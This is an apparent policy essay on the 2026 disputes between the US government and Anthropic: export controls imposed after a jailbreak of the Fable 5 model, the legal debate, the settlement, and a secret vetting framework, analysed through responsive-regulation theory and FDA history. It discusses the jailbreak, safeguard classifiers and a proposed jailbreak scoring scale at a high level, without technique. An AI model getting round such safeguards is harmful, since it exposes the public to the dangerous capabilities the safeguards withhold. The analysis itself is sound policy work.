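Commerce normally publishes export rules that apply to everyone, often after inviting comments. An "is-informed" letter like the one to Anthropic goes to a particular company and takes effect immediately, without publication or comment. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary license application involves, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

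Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the full sentence. Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties.

The phrase about foreign persons was the main reason the rule led to a shutdown for everyone. Under the "deemed export" concept in export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. A foreign person here is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could have complied with the geographical half of the rule by blocking connections from abroad, and it already kept its models out of adversary countries. But a user in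 Ohio may be a Canadian on a work visa, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it had no way to block only foreign persons.

The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The letter was also much broader than the reason for it. According to Reuters, Lutnick feared the military intelligence users of a few countries, and the regulation he cited covers exactly those users. Yet he also required a license for users in countries such as Canada and Denmark. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on those grounds as unprecedented. Officials might want a wide rule because an intelligence service can easily hide behind an account in a friendly country, but the letter did not restrict Americans' accounts, which a service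 can also hide behind.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer types a question and gets an answer, it isn't obvious what has left the country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered three things that Commerce might have been controlling. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined them again after Bloomberg published the letter.

| What Commerce might control | Whom this would reach | Main difficulty |
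|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it run | Foreign employees who work directly with the weights | Customers never receive them |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter identified neither the answers nor the controlled items they would help someone develop |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau's own past position is that "potential access" to a technology does not release it |

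The letter was plainly meant to stop any use of the running model, which is the hardest of the three to justify. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. Commerce's best reply would be that remote access allows distillation, in which a foreign lab asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own on the answers. Access would then slowly transfer the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still exempts that version.

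Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech, an argument also used in earlier disputes over encryption exports.

No court ruled on whether the restriction was legal. Legion LegalTech, the Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 over what it called "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no ruling prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another lab. Members of Congress had also questioned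 the legal basis in a letter to Lutnick six days after the shutdown, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's worry was reasonable. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was the same system with safeguards around it. Only those safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from the public, and officials who had just heard about one gap in them could not know how many more there were. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

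Anthropic replied the same night that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It argued that no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

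Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Kessler, because when a congresswoman asked him whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments but didn't say what it had concluded about Fable 5.

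Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or through it, but the comparison with other models is specific, and the government could easily repeat it. The jailbreak that led to the controls was probably minor. Officials may still have been right to want a pause, because a small gap may be a sign of larger ones. On that concern, Anthropic pointed to its testing before the launch, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Lutnick cited legal powers in his letter and gave no technical evidence.

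Some also suspect that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models. But an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. This amounts to a rule based on capability, which would be easier to believe if the government had published it before June 12 and an official had put their name to it.

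### Mythos 5 returns and OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The government made its first concession on June 26, for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from Lutnick's second letter, which lifted the license requirement for organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Officials could release the more dangerous version first because they could check a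 list of American infrastructure operators name by name, which they could never do with Fable 5's customers.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models. OpenAI said it had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and it hoped to make the models generally available within weeks. It also said this arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

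As far as it disclosed, OpenAI received no license requirement or deadline. OpenAI's case weakens the theory that the administration was only after Anthropic, though OpenAI had the advantage of being asked before its launch. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it is hard to say how free it was to refuse. That day, the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that an order advertised as a voluntary testing scheme had in practice created involuntary preapproval. GPT-5.6 is good evidence for that view, but Fable 5 is weaker evidence because Commerce would have claimed the power it used there even without the order.

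### What it took to lift the controls

When Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "approve" is odd because the product supposedly needed no approval.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement made the product somewhat worse for customers.

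For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign staff to work alongside the government's testers. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic may have offered much of this anyway, since some of it continues earlier cooperation and the company had spent ten weeks working with agencies on the approach behind the June order. But in the order, the government asks a lab only for access to the model, and Anthropic promised more than that while its main product was barred from sale.

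The dispute also produced a first draft of the missing standard for jailbreaks. Anthropic started work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

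Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first. That may well be the right result, but Anthropic designed the scale just after losing this argument. A company's own low score won't reassure a government that distrusts it, so someone else would have to do the scoring. The draft is a proposal among companies and doesn't bind any agency.

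### The White House and the access lists

In mid-July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest frontier models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic had chosen its own partners through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

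A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. That statement and the account from CNBC's sources can both be true in a narrow sense. If officials decide who gets early access, they control the early release without approving the model. Under the June order, the lab and the government choose early-access partners together, but CNBC's sources described something closer to the government telling the lab whom to choose. Nobody has published criteria for the choice, which leaves room for favouritism.

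That same week the White House launched the clearinghouse the order had called for, where companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable for that work, so the government has a legitimate security reason to be involved. An agency may know which water utility or rural bank most needs help, while a lab is more likely to think of its large customers.

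### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies' 60 days ended at the start of August. An official said the voluntary framework was finished on time, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials reviewed it with AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies at the review.

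Outsiders know about the framework's contents from leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. It exempts US open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Ramkumar's sources thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. They also warned that a lab and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

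The exemption for open models is easier to defend on economic grounds than on safety grounds. A lab can update the safeguards on a closed model or switch it off, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A check before release would therefore matter more for an open model that reached the threshold than for a closed one. The exemption is defensible on safety grounds only if open models are not yet that capable, and in that case a capability threshold would exclude them anyway.

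Some secrecy makes sense because the tests measure how well a model can break into computers, and labs could train their models to pass tests they had seen. But these reasons hardly apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long the decision may take and what a lab can do if it disagrees. By September a coalition from left and right was calling for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

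The public also learned less about the testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order. Those reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to compare the government's findings with a lab's claims. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

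Under a request made in September, US testers were to test models before the British government's testers, the UK AI Security Institute. Before June the two could work in parallel, and both had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. The order's wording may already imply this sequence, since it gives the US government its 30 days before any "other trusted partners" get a model, and a foreign institute could count as one. The UK institute could still test models, but if a lab keeps its launch date, whoever tests second has less time to find problems and the lab has less time to fix them.

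### The position in December 2026

Vetting is still voluntary on paper, since no statute requires a lab to show a new model to the government. At the July hearing, however, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that labs have now seen the "tools at our disposal" and can expect his bureau to use them on anyone who bypasses the order's process. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came up afterwards. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That is a fair description for a lab at the frontier, but too strong for developers of open models and companies whose closed models are some way behind, because they don't have to do anything.

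The only published criteria are those in the June order, and they give little detail. The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities above a threshold that the NSA's director sets using classified tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework itself was still secret on September 10. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

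Authority over new models is split between the government and the labs. The NSA's director determines which models are covered. The lab and the government are supposed to choose the early users together, although CNBC's sources say the administration now has more say. The lab still formally decides when to release a model to the public, but the Commerce secretary can overrule it by letter within hours, unless a court rules that export law does not reach that far. Kessler told the committee that he expects more rules on frontier releases. When Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should review the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

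## Does responsive regulation explain these disputes?

Kessler's remark that labs have now seen the "tools at our disposal" resembles advice that regulators have followed for decades. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that a regulator gets the most cooperation when it speaks politely and everyone knows it could respond much more harshly. They combined game theory with Braithwaite's years of interviewing executives and watching inspections in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes. Baldwin and Black (2008) think the theory leaves out a good deal, but in *Really Responsive Regulation* they still call it "hugely influential worldwide".

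Responsive regulation is mostly advice about what works. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, admitted that his own work had "no theory at all" of how regulators come to adopt a strategy, so it can't explain why Hegseth or Lutnick escalated so quickly. It does predict when a firm and a regulator can keep cooperating, and what tends to happen when an official escalates quickly. Those predictions fit the June dispute fairly well but the February one rather badly.

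### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end an old argument between people who think firms obey only when punished and people who think persuasion is enough. They thought both sides were right about some executives some of the time. If a regulator only persuades, firms that care only about money will take advantage. If it mostly punishes, it insults the people who meant to comply, and they stop volunteering anything. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was credible.

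The regulator should therefore start with persuasion and escalate only if the firm does not cooperate. The book's example of an enforcement pyramid has these steps, from the bottom up:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. suspension of the firm's license
6. permanent loss of the license

It is a pyramid because most of the activity should happen at the bottom. The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak. A regulator that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air will hardly ever dare to do so, and the station knows that.

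The severe sanction still has to exist. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found some agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used, such as a central bank that could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns" and suggest that the power at the top makes the polite conversation at the bottom work. The study could not measure which agencies got better results, so this part of the theory began as a hypothesis.

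Once the firm complies, the regulator should forgive it and go back down the pyramid to milder measures. This rewards compliance and treats good behaviour as the firm's real character, which Braithwaite thought would help make that true.

One of his reasons for starting with persuasion fits AI especially well. When technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, a regulator has to rely on firms to respect the purpose of the rules.

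A second pyramid applies to whole industries and rises from self-regulation to government rules with automatic punishment. Enforced self-regulation is one step up from the bottom. Each firm writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, but breaking the rules is an offence. If management overrules the compliance staff, the compliance director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.

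The labs' self-written safety frameworks look like the beginning of such a system. But no agency has to approve them, and neither of the 2026 disputes was about a lab breaking its own framework.

### When cooperation lasts

The mathematics behind the theory comes from John Scholz, who applied Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma to regulation. In each round, the lab and the regulator each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each one's payoff depends on both choices. A lab cooperates by building real safeguards and disclosing their weaknesses. A regulator cooperates by talking first and overlooking small faults.

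| Payoff | What the player and the other side do | For a lab | For a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 (temptation) | Player defects, other cooperates | It cuts corners while the regulator trusts it | It accepts the lab's disclosures and concessions, then imposes the strict measure anyway |
| R = 3 (reward) | Both cooperate | It sells its model under flexible rules | It gets safer models at little cost |
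| P = 1 (punishment) | Both defect | It pays for lawyers and does the minimum | It spends heavily on enforcement and learns little |
| S = 0 (sucker's payoff) | Player cooperates, other defects | It discloses a weakness and loses its product for it | It trusts a lab that is hiding a problem |

If they meet only once, defecting is better whatever the other side does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both sides reason this way, so each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

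Repetition can change this if the players use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, which combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A lab that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat regulator gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

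If the lab instead defects forever, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4, or one half.

The lab could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, getting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *w*²). Cooperation is at least as good as this only if *w* is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Since cooperation has to do at least as well as both kinds of cheating, *w* must meet the higher of the two thresholds, which is 2/3.

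| Weight on the next round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

A lab in the middle row would not want to break with the regulator permanently, but it would gain by cheating occasionally and repairing the relationship afterwards.

If *w* were only the chance of another round, 2/3 would mean that the players expect about three rounds, counting this one. That isn't many for a lab that releases a new model every few months, but it may be more than an official has in mind if they expect to leave office soon or want a result by Friday. Excluding a firm altogether removes the next round and with it the firm's reason to cooperate, so the threat of exclusion can encourage cooperation in a way that carrying it out can't.

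Tit-for-tat also works badly if the players disagree about what counts as defecting. Suppose both are playing it and the regulator mistakes one cooperative act for a defection. The regulator retaliates, the lab sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3, and another misunderstanding can leave both stuck at 1. Something like this may have happened in February. The Pentagon thought Anthropic was withholding lawful uses from the military, while Anthropic thought the Pentagon was going back on terms it had signed.

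### What a public vow changes

The 2026 disputes had large audiences, which this game leaves out. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which either leader can attack, give way or raise the stakes at any point. A leader who gives way incurs an "audience cost", which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. For the head of a lab, the audience might be employees and the customers who chose the company for its caution. For a cabinet secretary, it is the president and the president's supporters.

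Suppose that a lab would lose 3 by yielding and 5 in a conflict. In private, the lab yields. If its chief executive has publicly vowed not to, and the lab would lose another 4 by breaking the vow, it would now lose 7 by yielding, so it refuses. The vow can help the lab, because a government that would also rather avoid a conflict may now give way. The vow can also be honest, since in Fearon's model each side learns what the other really prefers through such audience costs.

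Problems start when both the lab and the government vow not to concede. Suppose the government faces the same losses as the lab, and a compromise would make each side lose 1.5. A side that makes any concession after its vow loses an extra 4.

| Who makes a vow | Outcome | Cost to the lab | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the lab | Government yields | 0 | 3 |
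| Only the government | Lab yields | 3 | 0 |
| Both | Conflict | 5 | 5 |

With two vows, each side would lose 5.5 by compromising and 5 by entering the conflict, so both choose conflict. Each side had a good reason to make a vow as long as the other didn't. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which later tried to estimate audience costs from real disputes between countries, found a similar pattern. Higher audience costs made a country stand firm and pushed its opponent to back down, but also encouraged countries to start disputes. Scholars disagree about how much the public minds a broken threat, as opposed to a bad policy, so the extra 4 may be too high for some audiences.

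Hegseth and Amodei had both committed themselves to positions before they met on February 24. Amodei had published his "bright red lines" in January, and Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, and Hegseth's order similarly made it harder for him to back down.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the two disputed ways. If so, a compromise would have changed little in practice, but the Pentagon would still have given up the principle that suppliers don't set conditions on lawful operations, which was public by February. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote in an email that he thought a deal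 was "very close", which also suggests that the two sides were closer in private than they could be in public.

The June dispute began with a private letter, and neither side had vowed never to give way. Anthropic switched its models off first and argued afterwards, and the two sides settled in eighteen days. Audience costs probably don't fully explain that outcome. Anthropic couldn't sell its main product during the dispute, which made the dispute far more expensive for the company than losing one customer had been.

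### How the two disputes measure up

Responsive regulation assumes a known rule, graded sanctions, one regulator with a consistent aim, and repeated dealings. Only the repeated dealings were clearly present in 2026.

Braithwaite described his subject as compliance with "a pre-given law", but in both disputes the sides were still fighting about what the rule should be. Anthropic had not broken its contract in February, and in June there was no standard for jailbreaks. This is probably the most damaging mismatch between the theory and these disputes, because without a known rule there is no agreed meaning of "defect", and both sides can sincerely believe that they are the ones retaliating.

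The Pentagon began with persuasion, since Michael and Amodei had been exchanging drafts for months. It then skipped the middle levels of the enforcement pyramid. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used statute instead. Congress had written part of this graduated approach into § 3252, which requires officials to rule out milder measures first.

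Judges ended up making some of the decisions about how severe the penalty should be. After the first rulings in March and April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had lost Pentagon work but not its other government business. The dispute stands roughly there now, and this outcome looks like a middle step that the government could have chosen in February.

Ayres and Braithwaite do not object to making an example of one firm, and they think word of it will reach the whole industry. But they want the regulator to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply, so that it gains a reputation for fairness as well as toughness. In June the persuasion lasted only an afternoon, and ninety minutes is not enough time to repair a safeguard.

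The government also acted as several regulators with conflicting positions. The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk while one of its own agencies, the NSA, was using Mythos. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, although its own testers had, according to Anthropic, praised the safeguards. Ayres and Braithwaite allow a regulator to be tough and friendly at once, for example by confronting an industry association while cooperating with one of its members. But in their example a single agency does both for a single purpose. A lab trying to learn from the government's reactions in 2026 would have concluded in February that it restricted its models too much and in June that it restricted them too little.

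Both disputes involved repeated dealings, and the June dispute also involved forgiveness. The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps as Anthropic cooperated. This closely resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call "super-punishments", in which a firm suffers a short, painful period that it can end sooner by helping with its own punishment. Anthropic took down its own models, sent staff to Washington, built a new classifier and got its product back. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this kind of cooperation to plea bargaining. But innocent people also accept plea bargains, and the evidence that the jailbreak was minor makes it a real possibility that Anthropic did something similar.

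The Pentagon has not forgiven Anthropic, and tit-for-tat would not require it to, because Anthropic never accepted the clause. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that, after winning in California in August, the company said it remained focused on "working productively with the government". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael posted a week later that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was legally correct because the designation under the other statute was still in force.

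Responsive regulation is most successful at explaining how the June letter affected other labs. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and no one has disclosed any further pressure. This is how a benign big gun is supposed to work. But Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that an agency's image of invincibility can collapse after one defeat in court. The Commerce Department's image is intact partly because no judge has ruled on the June letter.

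Tough enforcement may also discourage people from reporting problems to governments. Inspectors who arrive as friendly persuaders hear far more than those who arrive as tough enforcers, and in the nursing home study, staff tipped off the inspectors on almost every visit. Jassy's comment to the White House about Fable 5 was a kind of tip-off, and it ended with a worldwide shutdown. The next investor or partner who finds a flaw in a model may tell only the lab.

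### A military customer is not a regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote about regulators who want to protect other people from a product more than firms otherwise would. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted to use the product. In February it was asking for fewer restrictions, so "compliance" would have meant a less restricted model. A customer can also end its relationship with a firm, which a regulator normally can't.

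Some of the theory applies anyway. The repeated game needs only two parties who keep meeting, whether one of them is a safety inspector or an army buying software. Ayres and Braithwaite's account of motives also applies. They describe a taxpayer called Smith who pays because he thinks it is right, but resists when an auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him. Amodei said that he could not "in good conscience" accept the clause, and threatening to ruin the company was a poor way to persuade someone who objects on those grounds. He may also have had commercial motives, but Ayres and Braithwaite advise appealing to the better motive first.

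Responsive regulation's justification for punishment doesn't apply to a government acting only as a customer. A regulator punishes a firm for breaking a law that binds everyone, whereas a customer whose supplier refuses its terms has suffered no comparable wrong and can buy elsewhere. But an ordinary customer can't declare a supplier a national security risk or tell thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it. When Hegseth did these things, he was using the powers of a state, so it seems fair to judge him by the standards for a regulator, including notice and proportionality. Judge Lin made nearly the same distinction in August.

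At the May hearing in the other case, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government. They have a point, because judges are badly placed to decide what an army can rely on. But if the courts defer, any restraint has to come from inside the department, where the official who negotiated with Anthropic also wrote the assessment of how dangerous the company was.

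### Criticisms of the theory

Baldwin and Black point out that climbing the enforcement pyramid one step at a time can be a mistake when the risk is catastrophic. This is the best defence of what the Commerce Department did in June. If officials really believed that Fable 5 put a cyber weapon in the hands of the public, sending a warning letter first would have been absurd. But this exception depends on a sound assessment of the risk, and the department has published no assessment of the jailbreak. A regulator that can skip the lower steps just by calling a risk catastrophic isn't really following the pyramid.

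They also argue that it is hard to go back down, because harsh sanctions damage the relationship on which persuasion depends. The June dispute is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic afterwards promised the government more cooperation than before. It will be easier to tell how much of that is goodwill and how much is fear when the company next has bad news to report.

Baldwin and Black's own proposal, "really responsive regulation", would have regulators respond to five things besides whether a firm complies:

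- How the firm thinks. Anthropic treated its two limits as matters of principle, so pressure that works on a company haggling over price was likely to fail.
- The institutions around the regulator, which in these disputes included courts, Congress and other agencies.
- The logic of each regulatory tool. Export controls sort users by nationality, so they were a poor fit for a gap in a safeguard.
- How well the regulator's own system is performing. The government has not published any evaluation of whether the June controls made anyone safer.
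- Changes in any of these.

They developed this partly from fifty interviews at Britain's environment and food department, where the problem was often detecting violations. Fisheries inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and had no way of knowing how many violations they missed. Detection is also difficult in AI, and a ladder of sanctions is of little use if the regulator doesn't know whom to sanction. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, and the White House learned about the Fable 5 workaround from a phone call about something else.

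In the theory's defence, Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that the best strategy depends on context, history and the local regulatory culture. Baldwin and Black discuss the worry that their version demands more analysis than an agency has time for. Lutnick's department could not have worked through five headings in one afternoon, but it could have done some of that thinking before the launch.

Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) makes a different criticism, mainly of the theory's followers. Practitioners liked the pyramid because it endorsed their professional discretion, and scholars liked it because it made regulation look like a technical problem. Mascini argues that the literature then neglected the original book's central questions about how to regulate a capitalist economy. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) similarly warns that not every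 escalation or use of tit-for-tat is responsive regulation.

Braithwaite now says that listening matters more than the pyramid. He also insists on tripartism, which gives a third party, such as a public interest group, a part in the process. Neither dispute qualifies as responsive regulation by these criteria. Outsiders took no part in the talks that settled the June dispute, and a 90-minute deadline left little time for listening.

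*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* concludes that the "big gun", the severe sanction at the top, fails as a general theory of regulating social action. It cites research showing that nonviolent resistance movements are twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. This evidence is about resistance movements, so it doesn't refute the use of severe sanctions against companies, but it does show that having a harsher option in reserve isn't always an advantage.

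Braithwaite's evidence that the theory works includes a systematic review of how to deter corporate crime and more than a hundred working papers, many of them qualitative, from a research centre on the tax system. Tax offices enforce a known rule, so success there is weak evidence about a dispute over what the rule should be.

How firms respond to a punishment may matter more than how carefully the regulator grades it. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (2019) draws on ethnographic studies to hypothesize, but does not test, that tit-for-tat enforcement works only where regulators can bring law and morality into line. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agreement: people support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and regard those whom the law calls guilty as morally guilty.

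In June, Anthropic at least accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but denied that Fable 5 was one. In February, it rejected the clause, disputed the Pentagon's right to punish it for refusing, and did not think it had done anything wrong.

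## What do standoffs over drug safety show?

Drug companies accept that a government may keep an unsafe product off the market, a principle Anthropic accepted in June. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had that power over new drugs in the United States since 1938, and its rules are far more detailed than any for AI. People have still fought publicly over what the FDA should allow, and those fights led to some of its most important rules.

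### Thalidomide, 1960 to 1962

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling.

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she noticed that Merrell relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. She told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. For more than a year, Merrell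 kept sending material that Kelsey found inadequate, while a Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some patients taking thalidomide had developed nerve damage, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates 17 in the United States, where many doctors had handed out samples of the unapproved drug and some mothers had obtained it abroad.

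Few Americans knew about Kelsey's refusals until July 15, 1962, when Morton Mintz told the story in the Washington Post. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing, and his bill was at risk of failing. The scandal saved it, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10. Since then, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains, companies have had to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. The FDA must also explicitly approve each drug before it can be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object.

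The standoff was private, and Kelsey won it under a rule that already existed. Publicity came four months after Merrell had given up, too late to affect the outcome for thalidomide, but it led to a law that has greatly affected every drug since. The law was about effectiveness, although nobody doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative, because Kefauver's bill had started from a different complaint and was the one available when the public got angry. Congress also tightened control of experimental drugs, which dealt with the samples directly. If an AI model ever causes a comparable scandal, the law that follows may likewise depend on which bill is furthest along.

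### AIDS drugs, 1987 to 1992

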